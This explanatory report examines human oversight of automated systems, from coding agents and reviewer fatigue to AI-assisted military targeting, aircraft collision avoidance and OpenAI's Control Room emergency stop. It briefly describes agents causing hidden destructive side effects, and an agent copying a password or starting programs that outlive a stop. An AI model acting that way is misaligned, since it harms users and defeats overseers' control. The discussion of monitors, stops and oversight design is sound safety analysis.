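Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes aside so that the user can review their actual effects at the end of the session before accepting them. It still asks in advance about sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. In 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three remained on hold for the user. The system asked users fewer questions on routine tasks, but someone faced with a long list of changes at the end may still accept it unread.

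### How to tell whether anyone is reviewing

An organization can estimate from its own records whether its reviewers read the proposals they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft framework for banks and other financial firms, proposes several measures for this.

| Measure | Sign of routine clicking | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
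| Time to approval | Approvals come faster than anyone could read the request | The person may have been at lunch during a long wait |
| Edit rate | The reviewer never changes a proposal | Good proposals need few changes |
| Rejection rate | The reviewer never refuses a proposal | Harmful proposals may be rare |
| Planted errors | The reviewer approves proposals that contain deliberate mistakes | Reviewers may recognize the tests or become more alert because of them |

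Approval times are better evidence of careless review than of careful review. At four words a second, a 120-word proposal takes half a minute to read, so someone who approves it after three seconds can't have read it. Someone who approves it after a minute might have, but in the study of AI explanations, people who took longer weren't more accurate. An organization should also look at the distribution of times, because an average of 20 seconds could hide many approvals after one second and a few after several minutes.

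It takes a long record of decisions to tell from a reviewer's rejection rate whether they are considering the proposals. If 1% of proposals are bad, a perfect reviewer has a 61% chance of seeing no bad ones among 50, and so of rejecting none. That chance falls to about 5% after 300 proposals, which is roughly when a complete absence of rejections becomes suspicious.

Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether reviewers consider proposals, and it works like the control tasks suggested for drone operators. Hsu and colleagues suggest inserting harmless but clearly wrong proposals from time to time and intercepting any that the reviewer approves. Measuring a catch rate of around 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 62 planted errors, which is six weeks' work for one reviewer at two a day. The tests also make errors more common, which should keep reviewers more alert, so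 they may do worse once the tests stop.

Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by how people behave rather than how the software is configured. The third of their five tiers is for agents that need approval for every significant action. A firm could claim this tier only if its records showed that reviewers took time over proposals and sometimes edited or refused them. If reviewers consistently approved by reflex, the agent would move to the fourth tier, which is for agents that handle a whole task and ask for help when unsure. The firm would then have to plan for a person who is slow and disengaged when the agent does ask.

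The consequences of the action also matter in Hsu and colleagues' framework. Judged by consequences alone, an agent that reads records without supervision carries less risk than one that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. The framework is sensible, but it is still a working draft, and Hsu and colleagues report no trial of the measures on real reviewers.

### What European law requires

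Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation. Another article requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

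These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum review time or require tests with planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at every decision. A flexible standard is useful because ten seconds may be plenty for one decision and far too little for another, but a company could meet it with a clear display and a stop button while its staff approve everything unread. The article's effect will depend on whether regulators ask for evidence of what overseers actually do.

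For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the article requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The second check adds little if both people look at the same blurred photograph.

Many everyday coding agents fall outside the high-risk category, and the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Article 14 is therefore not mainly about either field.

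### Twenty seconds in Gaza

A military target normally passes through several checks. Analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the proposed strike and a commander decides. A "review time per target" can therefore cover anything from the final approval alone to the whole process.

The best-known figure, about 20 seconds per target, comes from an Israeli intelligence officer quoted in an April 2024 report by +972 Magazine and Local Call, two news outlets that cover Israel and the Palestinians. The officer described handling dozens of targets a day. The outlets interviewed six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that, according to the report, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

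The Israeli army disputed this account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Neither the outlets nor the army published records of how long reviews took. Just Security cites the reporting as an example of operators treating a machine's recommendation like a human decision. The reporting may show this, but the 20-second figure is one anonymous officer's recollection and can't be a reliable average for an army.

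If the account is accurate, the workload doesn't fully explain the haste. An officer with 50 targets in an eight-hour shift could spend nearly ten minutes on each, unless other duties filled the day. More time would also have helped little if the officer checked only whether the target was a man, because a male civilian whom the system had wrongly marked would pass that check whether it took 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

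### A thousand targets a day in Iran

The United States used AI on a much larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The main system was Maven, built by the software company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff identify and rank possible targets. It also used Claude, Anthropic's language model.

According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), the US credited these tools with about 1,000 targets a day. The Decoder reports that the tools suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, said AI targeting in this war was unusual because of its scale.

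The rate alone doesn't show how long people spent on each target. One person reviewing all 1,000 in 24 hours would have 86 seconds per target, while a hundred reviewers working 12 hours each could spend 72 minutes per target. As with robotaxi agents, the calculation requires the number of staff and the time each case takes, and the US military has published neither.

Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in a statement quoted by Newswav that AI could cut work that takes hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Both statements can be true even if the final decision is a routine click. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a concern that approval could become a "mere formality".

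### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the US and reported that it killed 157 people, including 123 children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Other counts of the dead are higher, including 182 from Iranian state media.

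The evidence about AI's role is much weaker than the evidence that the US carried out the strike. As of 23 October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its investigation. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from anonymous sources.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A US airstrike hit the school | UN fact-finding mission | Published finding |
| US records wrongly listed the site as military | Preliminary US inquiry and several news organizations | Consistent accounts, but no published inquiry |
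| Maven recommended the site for attack | People involved in the internal review, speaking to Bloomberg | Unconfirmed |
| Some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much | The same people | Unconfirmed |
| Staff ignored alerts to check old intelligence again | Three sources, speaking to CNN | Unconfirmed |
| New technology probably didn't cause the error | US officials, speaking to the New York Times | Preliminary and unpublished |

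Bloomberg also reported that Maven cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Specialists in preventing civilian harm didn't assess the Minab site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and changes to their team's role. Bloomberg didn't report that the software ordered the attack. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision.

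The officials who played down the role of technology spoke early in the inquiry. The published accounts don't settle how much of the work Claude did. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint of the New York Times article, adds that Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. But The Decoder attributes the first day's suggestions to Claude.

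The unconfirmed accounts are mostly compatible. Old information could have entered the system, the software could have repeated it, and people could have approved it. In that case, it is more useful to ask which check could have caught the mistake than whether a human or an AI was to blame.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent images with older ones. More time with the same information probably wouldn't have helped the reviewers, who needed both a reason to compare the images and time to do so.

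There may have been such a reason. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, writes that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the systems weren't connected and nobody saw the note. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN's sources said that the targeting platform repeatedly alerted staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored the alerts for "expediency". If that is right, staff dismissed the alerts the way a programmer clicks away a permission prompt.

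The military also had much more time than the pace of the first day suggests. The building was stationary, and the military had almost seven years after the analyst's note to correct its records. Only the final check had to be done in the hours before the attack, and commanders could have left this site off the list until someone had done that check.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares new satellite images with old records could address the failure directly. But staff may learn to ignore it if it produces many false alarms.

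### The case for speed

Military officers have serious reasons for wanting faster decisions. The side that observes, decides and acts first has an advantage, and an opponent's missile launcher may fire and drive away before a slow decision process finishes. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told ABC 17 News that commanders were having to work through their decisions much faster because of AI.

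Software can also search far more data than a person can. Task & Purpose reports that General Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, supports its use in selecting targets for this reason. In the same article, the retired Air Force general David Deptula distinguishes between AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike and AI that controls it. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had replaced work spread across eight or nine separate systems. People had spent time moving information between those systems by hand instead of thinking.

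Faster preparation could therefore give people more time to decide. Suppose a target takes four hours to prepare and one hour to review, and software cuts the preparation to six minutes. The same staff could then process the same number of targets and review each for almost five hours, or keep the one-hour review and process four and a half times as many. If commanders asked for 30 times the original number, staff would have only four minutes to review each one. The time available for review therefore depends on how many targets commanders demand.

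The case for speed is strongest for an incoming missile or a moving launcher, where people may die if the operator waits. It is weak for a building that will still be there the next day, so a single time limit for every target would be wrong in one case or the other.

In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) accepts that speed is valuable but argues that Western militaries can't keep their present form of oversight while working at machine speed. In British practice, a legal adviser judges whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser judges whether it would be wise. A lawful strike can still split an alliance or turn local people against the attacker, and no fixed rule can determine whether the strike is worth that risk. Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements people must make, and to use AI to improve oversight as well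 as to find targets.

### What the rules for weapons require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive doesn't specify how long an operator should have to decide, or require a person to approve every strike.

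It also applies to weapons, while Maven recommends targets for people to attack with ordinary missiles. Army doctrine is more relevant to that kind of decision. Global Security Review notes that the doctrine makes commanders the final authority for approving targets and accepting risk, and argues that humans therefore remain in the loop. The doctrine establishes who is responsible for the decision, but not how long they must spend on it or what they must check.

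The law of armed conflict sets a stricter test by requiring those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. What is feasible depends on the time available, which the attacker often controls. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that a party can't excuse a missed precaution by citing a time shortage it deliberately created. This argument is strong when the target is fixed.

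In July 2026, members of the US House from both parties introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill would require human oversight or approval whenever an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon system is used with lethal intent, and would make commanders verify AI-generated targets against a source that doesn't use AI. The second requirement demands more than a signature. At Minab, though, a check against an old military database would have met that requirement and still confirmed the mistake.

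On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House, held a hearing on military AI. The five witnesses, from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, warned that human approval may not be enough to keep decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Their warning is informed opinion about a risk and doesn't add to the evidence on how long reviewers in Iran took or why the missiles hit the school.

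International rules are at an earlier stage. A draft text discussed at UN talks in Geneva in September combined prohibitions with regulations and stressed the role of humans. Human Rights Watch welcomed this approach in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write the rules, and governments left open whether they will be binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The talks concern weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. Unless the rules extend beyond such weapons, they may not cover a person who takes 20 seconds to approve each target on a machine's list.

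### Code and targets compared

Both fields have the conditions for habituation because most proposals look reasonable, checking one properly takes far longer than approving it, and the work stops while the person checks. In some cases in both fields, the reviewer lacked the information needed to find the mistake, so more time alone wouldn't have helped.

Programmers are better placed to learn from their errors than people who approve strikes. In the filesystem reports that recorded when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed it immediately. Someone who approves a strike may never find out that the target was wrong, and so may keep approving out of habit. Many programmers can also recover their files, whereas nobody can reverse a strike. Restoring the files was easy in 31% of the reports that recorded whether it was possible, and impossible in 40%.

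Military review has an advantage over a programmer working alone because it involves more people. But that advantage shrinks if each reviewer assumes somebody else has verified the intelligence, or if they all consult the same record. In the Minab case, one person comparing two satellite images might have been more useful than several people approving the same outdated file.

Anyone can read hundreds of reports of coding accidents, and at least one developer has published approval rates. For military targeting, the public has only one disputed figure from Gaza and no review times from Iran. Both fields lack evidence on what share of mistakes reviewers catch.

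A company can test whether reviewers consider a machine's proposals by planting errors in their ordinary work. An army could do this in exercises by adding false targets to a realistic list and recording how many its staff reject and how long they take. Some of the false targets should be buildings whose use has changed since they were last recorded, because a reviewer who can spot a mistyped coordinate may still trust an outdated label.

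## What can designers do when there is too little time?

Even an attentive reviewer can't help if the situation is over before they understand it. When a decision takes longer than the time available, a designer can try to get the reviewer more time, ask for the decision earlier, or let the machine act without an answer.

### Getting more time

The most obvious remedy is to warn the operator earlier. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay on military command, Cowen and Williams (2021) describe an uncrewed boat with seaweed around its propeller. The automation raises the engine power to maintain speed, so the operator may see nothing wrong until the engine reaches full power. Cowen and Williams recommend that automation report when it is compensating for a problem. If the power needed rises by two percentage points a minute, a report at 80% of full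 power gives the operator ten minutes before the engine reaches its limit.

Earlier warnings are also wrong more often, because the machine has to predict further ahead. An extra 20 seconds doesn't help a pilot who has switched off the alarm, and LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report sponsored by the FAA, note that pilots of light aircraft often ignore or disable ground-collision warnings that sound needlessly.

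Cutting the car's speed by a third can give the driver almost five times as long to take over. With a seven-second time budget at 120 km/h, a driver who wants to make a firm but ordinary stop has only 1.4 seconds to take over. If the car detects the obstacle from the same distance at 80 km/h, the budget grows to 10.5 seconds and the stop needs a buffer of only 3.7 seconds, which leaves the driver 6.8. Driving slower makes journeys longer, so it makes most sense where the car is likely to need help, such as near roadworks.

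A machine can also enter a minimal risk condition, the safest state it can reach without human help. Level 3 cars must do this if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request. Several robotaxi companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't communicate with remote staff in time. Markey's office objected in its report that this assumes the car can pull over without advice. A car that can't determine whether a lane is open may also be unable to determine whether the hard shoulder is clear.

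Stopping can also move the danger to somebody else, as when a stationary robotaxi delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout. A designer therefore has to check that the safe state is still safe in the conditions that trigger a request for help, and when hundreds of machines enter it at once.

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Regulators have certified an emergency system that can land some light aircraft automatically, but landing takes minutes, so the system can't help a pilot who is a few seconds from hitting a hillside.

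### Deciding in advance

A person who has only seconds to decide during an emergency may have had hours to plan beforehand. Hubbard and colleagues recommend mission-type orders, which specify a goal and let the people in the field choose the method. In their overload model, each mistaken order then results in fewer requests to the leader.

The same approach works for machines. Before the boats leave harbour, the naval operator could allow them to follow any unknown vessel, require them to stay 200 metres away from it, and forbid them to block its path without approval. The operator can choose each of these rules carefully because there is time to compare it with alternatives.

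Engineers can write some limits as a rule that the controller enforces continuously. One such rule uses a control barrier function, h, which measures how far the machine is from the limit:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

For the boats, h is the distance to the vessel minus 200 metres. If α is 0.1 per second, a boat 300 metres away may approach at up to ten metres per second, and one 220 metres away at up to two. A boat 200 metres away may not come any closer. The controller changes the boat's course or speed only when the planned movement would break the rule. A real version must also allow for how quickly the boat can slow down.

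*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies this technique to an experimental F-16 fighter. It describes many aircraft collision-avoidance systems as supervisors that interfere with the pilot only when safety is threatened.

Limits set in advance fail when nobody foresaw the situation. A boat that keeps 200 metres away from every unknown vessel would also keep away from one whose crew was drowning. The limits also have to be based on something the machine can measure, and distance is much easier to measure than hostile intent.

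### Acting at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness in a hard turn or lost track of which way is up. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) therefore takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction*, one part of such a system predicts the aircraft's path and another flies the escape manoeuvre.

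The Air Force's collision avoidance system waits until an aware pilot would already have acted, rather than measuring whether the pilot is conscious. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the system's developers found that point. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

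The developers used these tests to set a "nuisance budget". It begins when pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery premature and ends when the most forceful recovery would barely clear the ground. Aviation Today (2018) cites Lockheed Martin test pilot Billie Flynn as saying that testing put an aware pilot's last chance to prevent a crash at 1.5 seconds.

Earlier designs had used height instead of time. At 900 km/h, a 5 g recovery from a 30-degree dive uses about 210 metres of height, and another 1.5 seconds of diving uses about 190, so the system would have to act at about 400 metres. In a 10-degree dive at the same speed, it could wait until about 90 metres. These figures assume flat ground, constant speed and an immediate pull-up. A system that always acted at 400 metres would often interrupt pilots who were still in control.

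The closer a diving aircraft gets to the ground, the more likely it is that a pilot who hasn't pulled up is incapacitated. Suppose the pilot is incapacitated in one dive in 10,000. If one aware pilot in 1,000 would still be diving when the system acts, about ten of every 11 activations would be unnecessary. If the system waits until only one aware pilot in a million would still be diving, 99% of its activations would be needed.

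This is why the developers ranked avoiding a collision below doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Pilots can switch the system off, and the 15 test pilots Lyons and colleagues interviewed trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms.

Its record is good. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 F-16s and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. Each count assumes that the pilots would otherwise have crashed, which is a safer assumption for an unconscious pilot than for a disoriented one. The often-quoted figure that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes is a design goal based on past accidents.

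AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* describes a pilot who lost consciousness during a practice fight, woke to an instructor shouting "recover, recover", and needed perhaps 30 seconds to bring the aircraft under control. A warning a second or two before impact could not have saved someone in that state.

Acting so late leaves almost no room for a veto. In NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, Mark Skoog, who helped test an early version that pilots could always override, says that even a slight push in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum altitude. Yet *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lists the pilot's ability to intervene as a requirement, and the 737 MAX crashes show why pilots need that ability. A separate disconnect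 switch seems a better compromise than letting any pressure on the stick cancel the recovery, because a disoriented pilot is likely to push the wrong way.

Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots might fly more recklessly if they believe that the system will always save them.

### From fighters to civilian aircraft

Airliners carry a system to prevent midair collisions, which tells pilots to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach to another aircraft. Its designers assume that pilots respond within five seconds, but the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air-traffic research partnership, reports that pilots often don't respond exactly as expected. On some of its aircraft, Airbus has linked the system to the autopilot, which flies the manoeuvre.

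LeClair and colleagues want to bring automatic ground-collision avoidance to light aircraft. Autopilots in these aircraft generally pull less than 2 g, so recovery has to start earlier. Air Force test crews treat a dive as routine if they have more than eight seconds to recognize an error and as high risk below 2.5 seconds. Below 1.5 seconds, they require a trusted automatic recovery system. For a disoriented civilian pilot, LeClair and colleagues consider an automatic recovery acceptable with four to ten seconds left. They base this range partly on a limited programme of 53 test flights, so it is a starting point for regulators, not an established limit.

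LeClair and colleagues also propose that the system must fail less often than an average pilot would with the same time left. If the pilot would hit the ground in one flight in 1,000 from that point, the system must fail in fewer than one in 1,000. They would apply this standard only to systems that start from an emergency, because a failed rescue then leaves the pilot little worse off. It would be a poor standard for a machine that can create a new danger.

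### What should silence mean?

Most decisions are less clear-cut than how to respond to an imminent crash, and the designer has to choose what the machine will do if the operator doesn't answer. Under command by permission, it waits for approval, whereas under command by negation, it goes ahead unless somebody objects.

Hubbard and colleagues favour command by negation for overloaded teams. A leader with too many messages has to ignore some of them. Under command by permission, each ignored message leaves a unit waiting, perhaps while a threat approaches, whereas under command by negation the unit carries on. The argument is sound if the units' plans are mostly good, but Hubbard and colleagues acknowledge that simple models like theirs can only provide ideas for testing.

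The main objection is that the system treats silence as consent, even when the operator hasn't read the proposal. An operator who disagrees may also object too late. Suppose the time an operator needs to recognize a bad proposal and object is lognormal, with a median of eight seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5.

| Veto window | Objections that arrive too late |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 83% |
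| 10 seconds | 33% |
| 15 seconds | 10% |
| 20 seconds | 3% |
| 30 seconds | 0.4% |

With a ten-second window, about a third of objections come too late, even though the window is longer than the typical response time. The table assumes that the operator starts on the proposal immediately. An operator who spends the first five seconds finishing another task has only five left, and 83% of the objections will be late.

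Late answers can also do harm under command by permission. Suppose the machine makes 100 proposals, five of them bad, and a third of the operator's answers are late. Under command by permission, where silence means no, about 31 good actions don't happen in time. Under command by negation, where silence means yes, those 31 go ahead, but so do one or two bad ones before the operator has judged them. There are 19 good proposals for every bad one, so command by negation is better if a bad action does less than 19 times as much harm as missing a good one.

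A longer window reduces the number of late answers but doesn't change that ratio. The ratio falls if bad proposals take longer to judge, because a larger share of the late answers then concerns bad proposals.

The calculation leaves out how the arrangement changes the operator's behaviour. Cowen and Williams prefer active consent, except when almost no time is left, because it keeps the operator engaged and discourages blind trust in the machine. They don't test these effects, and approval fatigue among users of coding agents suggests that a required click can also become a habit.

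Command by negation works best when the machine can abandon an action it has already started, which is impossible once a gun has fired. If a boat can turn back without harm for 20 seconds after setting off, a ten-second countdown effectively gives the operator 30 seconds to object, and only 0.4% of objections come too late.

### Emergency stops for AI systems

An emergency stop ends an activity already under way. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks AI models at work across the company's research computers. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

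凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a job. Monitoring software sends it the job's identification number. When the job next requests model output, the server checks whether the job may still run and refuses the request if not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that temporarily stores earlier authorizations, and OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests for model output until it works again.

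Deciding to stop can take much longer than stopping. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring surfaces concerning activity. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total.

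The rule puts the burden of proof on continuing, which makes sense when a pause does much less harm than a security breach. Somebody still has to see the alert and act on it, but some other stops don't need a person. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes training without an internet connection and an automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

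These safeguards use a lot of resources. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used to produce their output, and said that stricter security had brought great cost and delays to its research. A fault in Control Room can also halt safe work. That is acceptable for a research job, which usually does no harm while it is stopped, but halting by default after a fault would be disastrous in an aircraft's flight controls.

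Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has done. In 35 seconds, an agent could copy a password or start a program that keeps running without it. Isolating the model beforehand reduces that damage, so a stop button works best together with limits set in advance.

### Matching the method to the decision

The right choice depends on whether anyone can undo a wrong action, how much time is available and how much harm comes from doing nothing.

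| Can a wrong action be undone? | Time available | Harm from doing nothing | Suitable method | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly | Seconds | Very high | The machine acts at the last moment and then returns control | An F-16 about to hit the ground |
| Mostly | Seconds or minutes | Moderate | Command by negation, with a way to abort | A boat that proposes to follow an unknown vessel |
| No | Seconds or minutes | Low | The machine stops or waits, then asks | A robotaxi unsure about a school bus |
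| No | Hours or days | Low | Command by permission, with no countdown | An attack on a fixed building |
| No | Seconds or minutes | Very high | Strict limits set in advance, and more warning time if possible | A ship that may be under attack |

Auto GCAS is an unusually easy case for automation because an unnecessary pull-up annoys the pilot, while a missed one is fatal. It is therefore weak evidence that machines should make other urgent decisions.

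A ship that may be under attack is a much harder case, because both firing and waiting can kill people. Longer-range sensors would give a crew like that of the USS Vincennes more time to recognize an airliner. Commanders could also limit automatic fire to small, fast objects just above the waves, where no airliner cruises, and leave everything else to a person. That limit would protect an airliner at normal height, but a missile approaching from that height might hit the ship before a person decided whether to fire.
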